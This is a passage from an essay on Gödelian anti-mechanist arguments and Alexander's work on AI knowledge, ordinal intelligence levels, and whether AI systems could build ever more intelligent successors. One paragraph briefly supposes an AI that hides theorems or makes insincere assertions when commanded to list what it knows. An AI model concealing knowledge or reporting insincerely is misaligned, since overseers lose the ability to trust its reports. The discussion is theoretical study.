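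They defend this restriction on the grounds that the students rely on the teacher's word and cannot foresee whether the teacher will later say something contradictory. That is reasonable for facts about exams, but it does not carry over well to Lucas's mathematician, who can check a proof and so is more like the boy in Plato's *Meno*. They contrast their students with that boy, who could have discovered geometry without Socrates, and allow that such a student might well know his own truthfulness.

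Schwarz (2025), in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, objects to Lucas's argument using a version of the paradox in Benacerraf's appendix, with "know" in place of "prove". The paradox concerns a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not know G". Arithmetic and one instance of truthfulness, "if I know G, then G", are enough to prove G. If I know these premises and can follow the proof, then I know G, which contradicts G. The argument assumes knowledge of one's own truthfulness only in that one instance.

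Schwarz regards truthfulness as part of the concept of knowledge, so he thinks the easiest solution is to deny that one can come to know G by going through its proof. But that is how Lucas's human comes to know a Gödel sentence. Alexander's work suggests denying instead that the reasoner knows the instance. Schwarz suspects that our concept of mathematical knowledge is subtly inconsistent and that no serious philosophical argument should rest on it.

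A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the problem may come from the concept of truth. If we replace "I know G" with "G is true and the sky is blue", similar steps "prove" that the sky is not blue. Schwarz had also offered a version about belief, which, unlike knowledge, need not be true, but in April 2026 he conceded a gap in it. Someone can believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing the long arithmetical sentence that expresses this. The version about knowledge is still a good reason for caution about Lucas's argument and about any firm claim that people do or do not know their own truthfulness.

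### From idealized knowers to AI systems

Stewart Shapiro doubted that Gödel's theorems could undermine any plausible form of mechanism, because applying them to people or machines takes so many idealizations. Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, replies that this does little to help mechanists, who want their view to be right, not too vague to refute. Applying such results to AI also takes idealization, because a computer in use receives new information and acts on it, while a knowing machine is a fixed list of sentences.

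Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) proposes a thought experiment to get from one to the other. An experimenter commands a group of agents to do nothing until further notice except utter facts that they know and can express in a certain formal language, then cuts off all their sensory inputs. Because the agents can no longer learn from their surroundings, each would utter a fixed set of sentences from then on, given unlimited time. An agent may reason in any terms it likes; for example, it might accept a mathematical claim because a trusted professor vouched for it, and then utter only the claim.

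Alexander lists ways this could go wrong. An agent might say "1 = 0" out of spite, fall silent, or demand its senses back. It might utter A and "A implies B" but never B. An honest agent might trust a dishonest one and repeat its errors. He says we can say little about such agents, and applies his results only to the well-behaved ones.

A year later Alexander turned the command into a definition. AI researchers who heard about knowing machines had kept asking what it means for an AI to know something. Alexander answers in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) that an AI knows a sentence of epistemic arithmetic (EA) if it would eventually list that sentence when told, "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know." He assumes that the AI is a deterministic machine that understands everyday English, obeys, and never tires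 or makes arithmetical mistakes. Since a deterministic machine produces the list, the set of known sentences is computably enumerable, and the AI is a knowing machine.

The definition looks circular because "know" appears in the command. Alexander replies that the AI's response depends on how the AI understands the word, not on how philosophers define it. If we kept the command but said that the AI "groks" the sentences it lists, the definition would no longer look circular. He compares this to asking a calculator for 0⁰. Some calculators return 1 and others return an error, and we can define "the 0⁰ of this calculator" as whatever it returns. The defence works only if the AI is separate from whoever applies the definition, so an AI could apply the definition to other AIs that it builds, but not to itself.

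A simpler test would ask the AI, "Do you know φ? (Yes or no)". Alexander proves that this fails for any AI that never says yes to a falsehood:

1. Suppose that the AI says yes to every theorem of Peano arithmetic.
2. Ask it whether it knows that a given program halts. If the program halts, Peano arithmetic proves this, so the AI says yes. If the program runs forever, the claim is false, so the AI does not say yes.
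3. We could then decide by computer whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. So there is some theorem to which the AI does not say yes.
4. Among all such theorems, choose one with the shortest possible proof. Either it is an axiom, or it follows from two earlier lines ψ and ψ → φ. Those lines have shorter proofs, so the AI says yes to both.

The AI therefore either fails to "know" some axiom of arithmetic or fails to draw a one-step conclusion from things it knows, and an idealized reasoner should do neither. Listing avoids the problem because the AI never has to decide by a deadline that a sentence will not appear.

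With this definition, Alexander can ask which theorems about knowing machines hold for AI. Every suitably idealized AI is a knowing machine, but many knowing machines are not AIs. If no knowing machine can have a property, then no such AI can have it. Reinhardt's refutation therefore applies directly, and such an AI cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. But if some knowing machine has a property, an AI may still be unable to have it, because that machine may be one that could not hold a conversation. Carlson's theorem is therefore only evidence that an AI could know that it is a machine, and Alexander's machine that knows its own code is only evidence that an AI could know its code.

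### Testing the assumptions

The qualifier "suitably idealized" matters because the impossibility results apply only to AIs that satisfy the relevant axioms. Alexander presents E1 to E4 as a way to classify AIs, not as laws that every AI obeys.

If an AI is commanded to list what it knows and hides a theorem, that theorem counts as unknown under the definition. Alexander's proof that the list matches the AI's own understanding of "know" assumes that the AI obeys. Even if it doesn't, Alexander's theorems still apply to the list if the list satisfies their axioms. They limit what an AI would assert under this command, even if the assertions are insincere.

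Any real computer stops after finitely many sentences, whereas E1 requires infinitely many. Alexander treats this as an idealization, like the frictionless plane in physics, but more time alone is not always enough. Suppose a language model always outputs the most probable next word based on a fixed number of preceding words. It has finitely many possible contexts, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the output repeats. The model would therefore list only finitely many different sentences, however long it ran. It could satisfy E1 only with an outside memory that grows without limit.

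**Closure under logic.** If an AI lists φ and φ → ψ but never lists ψ, E2 fails. For plain arithmetic, a simple repair is to have a second program take the AI's list and add everything that follows from it. If everything on the list is true, so are the additions, and the theorems can apply to the AI and the program together. Sentences about knowledge are harder to repair, because Kψ means that the AI itself would list ψ, and the AI still doesn't list it.

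Mistakes do more damage when an AI lists every logical consequence of what it lists. If such an AI lists "1 = 0" together with the axioms of arithmetic, it lists every sentence. Reinhardt's refutation does not apply to this AI, whose list includes both correct statements of its own code and the statement that it is truthful.

However, an AI that believed some falsehoods about numbers would still face the trade-off, as long as it reasoned in the way Löb's derivation requires and never contradicted itself. The derivation uses the machine's logic, its code and its knowledge of E2 and E4, but does not depend on what the machine knows being true. If such a machine lists Kψ → ψ for every sentence ψ, it lists every sentence, including 0 = 1.

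## Ranking machines by ordinals, and the argument against an intelligence explosion

A truthful machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness, but it may know both of these things about another machine. Alexander used the ordinals to work out what follows when it does, and the result led him to doubt that AI systems could keep designing ever more intelligent ones.

### Programs that print programs

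The ordinals begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers. It is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω·2. For any set of ordinals, there is a least ordinal greater than all of them. But every descending sequence of ordinals, such as ω·2, ω+5, ω, 17, 3, stops after finitely many steps. Alexander's argument depends on this fact.

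Logicians use programs to name infinite ordinals because nobody can write them as strings of digits. Alexander simplifies a system of Stephen Kleene's, so that a program is an ordinal notation if everything it prints is an ordinal notation. The program stands for the least ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs stand for. This definition is recursive, and its base case is the program "End", which stops at once without printing anything. "End" meets the condition trivially and stands for 0.

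| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | End | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | Print('End') | 2 |
| L | End, Print('End'), Print('Print('End')'), and so on forever | ω |
| Print(L) | L | ω+1 |
| M | L, Print(L), Print(Print(L)), and so on forever | ω·2 |

L is a short loop that prints the text "End", then repeatedly wraps the last text it printed in a Print command and prints the result. M is the same loop starting from the text of L. Alexander takes the smallest set of programs that fits the definition. This excludes, for example, a program that prints its own text, which would have to stand for an ordinal greater than itself.

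For the same reason, no program lists all the notations. Suppose a program p printed every notation and nothing else. All of p's outputs would be notations, so p would be one too, and p would have to print itself.

Program numbers are easier to use in proofs. A number n is a notation if every member of W_n is a notation, and |n| is the ordinal it stands for. An ordinal is computable if it has a notation.

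### The intelligence level

Alexander defines the intelligence level of a knowing machine as the least ordinal greater than |n| for every number n that the machine knows to be a notation. The machine must know that n is a notation, not just print it. Every truthful knowing machine has a computable level. Some program lists the numbers that the machine knows to be notations. Since the machine is truthful, these numbers are all notations, so the program's own number is also a notation, and it stands for the machine's level.

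Earlier proposals for measuring machine intelligence, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, give an AI a real number based on the rewards it earns across many environments. Alexander imagines a master machine that designs a series of subordinates, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but keeps them all less intelligent than itself. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) proves that real numbers cannot represent this accurately if "significantly more intelligent" means scoring at least some fixed amount r higher. After k steps the subordinates' scores have risen by at least k·r, so one eventually passes the master. Ordinals avoid the problem, since the subordinates can have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on while the master has level ω.

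This case against real numbers is weaker than it may seem. If the steps between scores can shrink, the subordinates can score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on while the master scores 1. Real numbers could even put all the computable ordinals in the right order, because there are only countably many of them. But later scores would be nearly equal, and Alexander points out that tiny measurement errors would then hide the differences between them.

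Alexander also argues that the ordinals measure something like intelligence. Going from ω·2 to ω·3 to ω·4 repeats one trick, but reaching ω·ω requires noticing the trick and writing a program that repeats it. After ω³, ω⁴ and so on, reaching ω^ω takes another new idea. He conjectures that each such leap takes strictly more intelligence than the ones before it. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), he compares the notations to a ladder. A machine that reached a rung by some technique could also repeat the technique, so climbing much higher requires inventing a new one. No machine can climb the whole ladder, because no program lists all the notations.

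But a programmer can also raise a machine's level by giving it the single axiom "n is a notation", where n really does stand for a huge ordinal. Even a dull machine given this axiom may outrank a far more capable one that had to find its notations for itself, because the level measures what a machine knows about ordinals, regardless of how it learned it.

### Total endorsement

One machine, A, totally endorses another, B, if A knows both B's codes and B's truthfulness. Writing K_B for B's knowledge, this means:

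- A knows K_Bφ → φ, for every formula φ and all values of its free variables;
- for every formula φ whose only free variable is x, there is a number n such that A knows ∀x(K_Bφ ↔ x ∈ W_n).

Alexander proves that if A totally endorses B, then A has a higher level than B. He assumes that the machines are truthful and know that if every member of W_y is a notation, then y is a notation. O(x) means "x is a notation".

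1. For some n, A knows ∀x(K_B O(x) ↔ x ∈ W_n), because it knows B's codes.
2. A knows ∀x(K_B O(x) → O(x)), because it knows that B is truthful.
3. A therefore knows that every member of W_n is a notation, by E1 and E2.
4. By the fact about notations, A knows O(n).
5. Since A is truthful, line 1 is true, and W_n contains exactly the numbers that B knows to be notations. So |n| is the least ordinal greater than all of theirs, which is B's level.
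6. A's level is greater than |n|, by line 4, and so it is greater than B's.

Suppose, for example, that B knows notations for every finite ordinal but for no infinite one. Its level is then ω. A knows of a program that lists B's notations, and knows that they are all genuine, so A knows that the program is itself a notation. The program stands for ω, so A's level is at least ω+1. If A also knows what the Print command does, it can work out notations for ω+1, ω+2 and so on, so its level is at least ω·2.

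The example also shows why the exact definition of the level matters. The abstract of the 2019 paper calls it the "supremum" of the ordinals whose notations the machine knows, which is the least ordinal that none of them exceeds. Under that definition, B's level would still be ω, but an A that knew a notation for ω and for nothing larger would also have level ω, so the theorem would be false.

It follows that no infinite sequence of these machines exists in which each totally endorses the next, since their levels would descend forever. Alexander (2011) had already announced this result for machines that can comprehend computable ordinals, in the seminar talk *Well-foundedness of machine knowers*. No such machine totally endorses itself either, because its level would have to be greater than itself. This is Reinhardt's theorem again, for machines that know the fact about notations, but the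 proof uses no self-referring sentence. If a machine endorsed itself, it would know that n is a notation, where program n lists everything the machine knows to be a notation. Program n would then print n, which is impossible if n is a notation. Alexander leaves the symbols for addition and multiplication out of the language to emphasize that the proof doesn't use Gödel's method.

### Families of machines

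Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, asks which patterns of knowledge are possible among infinitely many machines at once. The paper speaks of theories that refer to one another, but each theory corresponds to a machine that knows its consequences. Arrange the machines in a partial order that a program can list and in which no sequence descends forever. Alexander builds two kinds of truthful family:

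| | Whose exact codes each machine knows | Whose truthfulness each machine knows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact codes first | every machine's, including its own | that of the machines below it |
| Own truthfulness first | those of the machines below it | its own and that of the machines below it |

The family that puts exact codes first extends Alexander's machine that knows its own code, and the proof again uses the recursion theorem. The other family extends Carlson's theorem, and the proof needs his ordinal methods. In both families, each machine totally endorses every machine below it but not itself.

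If the machines also know the basic facts about notations, the order cannot contain an infinite descent, but it can if they know only arithmetic. Suppose that such families existed only for orders without an infinite descent. We could then use the existence of a family to define which listable orders have no infinite descent, in the language of arithmetic plus a symbol for arithmetical truth. That language is too weak to define this, so at least one order with an infinite descent has a truthful family, though the proof does not identify which.

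There are therefore infinite chains of truthful machines, each totally endorsing the next, as long as the machines have no concept of an ordinal notation. Alexander does not think this helps real AI, because an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would understand such concepts.

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, found a similar contrast in theories that do not mention knowledge. There are infinite chains of sound theories in which each proves that the next is consistent. A stronger requirement is that each theory prove that the next proves only true statements of the form "for every set X of numbers, ...", where the rest refers only to numbers and X. They show that no infinite chain meets this requirement if all its theories contain a standard basic theory of sets of numbers and do in fact prove only true statements of this form. Since "n is a notation"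 can be put in this form, the result is good independent evidence that the limit on chains comes from what the machines can express about ordinals.

### Why a creation should rank below its creator

In an intelligence explosion, one AI system designs a more intelligent one, which designs a still more intelligent one, and so on. Alexander argues that the endorsement theorem counts against this. Suppose that system S designs system T, and so knows T's code. T is meant to be highly intelligent, so S will design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods, and will know that it has done so. If we isolate both systems and have them list what they know, the machine we get from S totally endorses the one we get from T. T therefore has a lower level than S, so even the first step of an explosion doesn't happen.

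Someone who rejects the measure still has to accept that no infinite chain of endorsements exists, and Alexander takes this to disprove, or at least severely limit, an explosion. However, the result sets no useful limit on the number of generations, because a first system with level ω can be followed by any finite number of them, each with a lower level than the one before. Overall, Alexander concludes only that an explosion is not inevitable, even for very advanced AI.

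He also points out that the theorem would not apply if two systems each wrote part of a third and kept that part secret from the other, because neither would know the whole code. The third system could then rank above both. If the two trusted each other, both could still trust it.

This reminded Alexander of the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin. According to the law, there is no infinite line of organisms in which each is the only parent of the next. Even plants that seem to fertilize themselves occasionally cross with others, such as when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen. Alexander proves a version for truthful AGIs. If each AGI in an infinite line creates the next and knows that the next is truthful, some must have more than one creator. The proof assumes that a lone creator always knows its creation's code.

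Even if two creators keep secrets from each other, their child would rank below a single earlier system that made them both and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs. If a lone creator chooses its child at random from several candidates and knows that the child will be truthful, it must know that every candidate is truthful, so all of them rank below it. Alexander speculates that people who want many capable AGIs should build a variety of them, while people worried about losing control should limit the variety, in the extreme case to one.

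### Objections and replies

Alexander accepts that a child could be much faster than its parent and better at solving practical problems, but says that without outside help the descendants' knowledge must eventually degenerate. His concession is a large one, because most people would call a series of ever faster and more skillful systems an intelligence explosion, whatever happened to their knowledge of ordinals.

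A child might also learn things after its creation that its parent never knew. Alexander replies that at any time the child has made only finitely many observations, so we could tell the parent what they were before isolating the two systems and comparing them. But this compares the child with a better-informed parent, so it does not show that the parent, as it was when it built the child, ranks higher. The parent must also know that the child has stayed truthful, which is harder to know if the child has been listening to other people.

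The objection that the child may take too much computation to simulate is easier to answer, because the parent never has to run the child's code. It can write a general program that simulates any system listing its notations, insert the child's code, and reason about the resulting program.

Alexander allows that there may be no one true measure of intelligence, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for his. He defends the measure by arguing that a general AI should be able to attempt any well-defined task, including naming large ordinals, and that the theorems hold whatever we call the measure. This last point is true, but the theorems limit an intelligence explosion only if greater intelligence requires greater knowledge of ordinals.

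### A child that outranks its parent

A truthful machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself. Alexander addresses this case by arguing that the machine cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself. But the copy still has the same level as the original. A lone creator can therefore avoid the decline by building a machine whose truthfulness it cannot establish, and with a small change it can do better.

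Let P be a truthful machine that knows its own code and the fact about notations. P can write a program, numbered m, that lists exactly the numbers P knows to be notations. P then builds a child, C, that knows everything P knows and also assumes that P is truthful, so C has the axiom K_Pφ → φ for every φ.

1. C is truthful. Everything P knows is true, and so is the assumption that P is truthful, so whatever follows from them is true.
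2. C ranks higher than P. It knows P's code and truthfulness, so it totally endorses P. In particular, C knows that m is a notation, and m stands for P's level.
3. P cannot know that C is truthful. P wrote C's code and knows it. If P also knew that C is truthful, it would totally endorse C, and each would have a higher level than the other.

The family of machines that puts exact codes first contains such pairs. If P is below C in the order, each machine knows both machines' codes, and C also knows that P is truthful. Alexander proves this for machines that know arithmetic but not notations. The same proof works if we add the fact about notations, because that fact is true whatever the machines know.

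P and C could even be the first two generations of an endless series that requires no collaboration. Each machine in the series is truthful, knows the exact code of the next, and ranks higher than the one before.

None of this contradicts the endorsement theorem, which assumes that the parent knows its child is truthful. The weak point is Alexander's step from "S wants T to be truthful" to "S knows that T is truthful". P might have good evidence for trusting C, such as a long record of correct answers, without being able to prove that C is truthful. The example isn't much of an explosion, though, because each child gains its higher level from one routine assumption, without any new idea. That is another reason to doubt that the level measures intelligence.

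The argument still shows that a lone creator who knows its creation's code cannot both know that the creation is truthful and give it a higher level than the creator's own. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats a broader version of this trade-off as a problem to solve: how an AI system could build a successor that is more intelligent than itself and still trustworthy and helpful. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a similar difficulty for a machine that wants to rewrite its own code. By Löb's theorem, the machine cannot affirm that even its existing reasoning is sound. The paper suggests letting the new agent think but not act, so that the old one can approve its judgments one at a time instead of vouching for all of them in advance.

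AI systems now help developers build successor models by writing code, producing training data and running experiments. Developers who have a new model's software and parameters arguably know its code in the sense that the theorem requires. But the theorem does not apply, because neither the developers nor their AI systems know that everything the new model would assert is true, and today's models do assert falsehoods.
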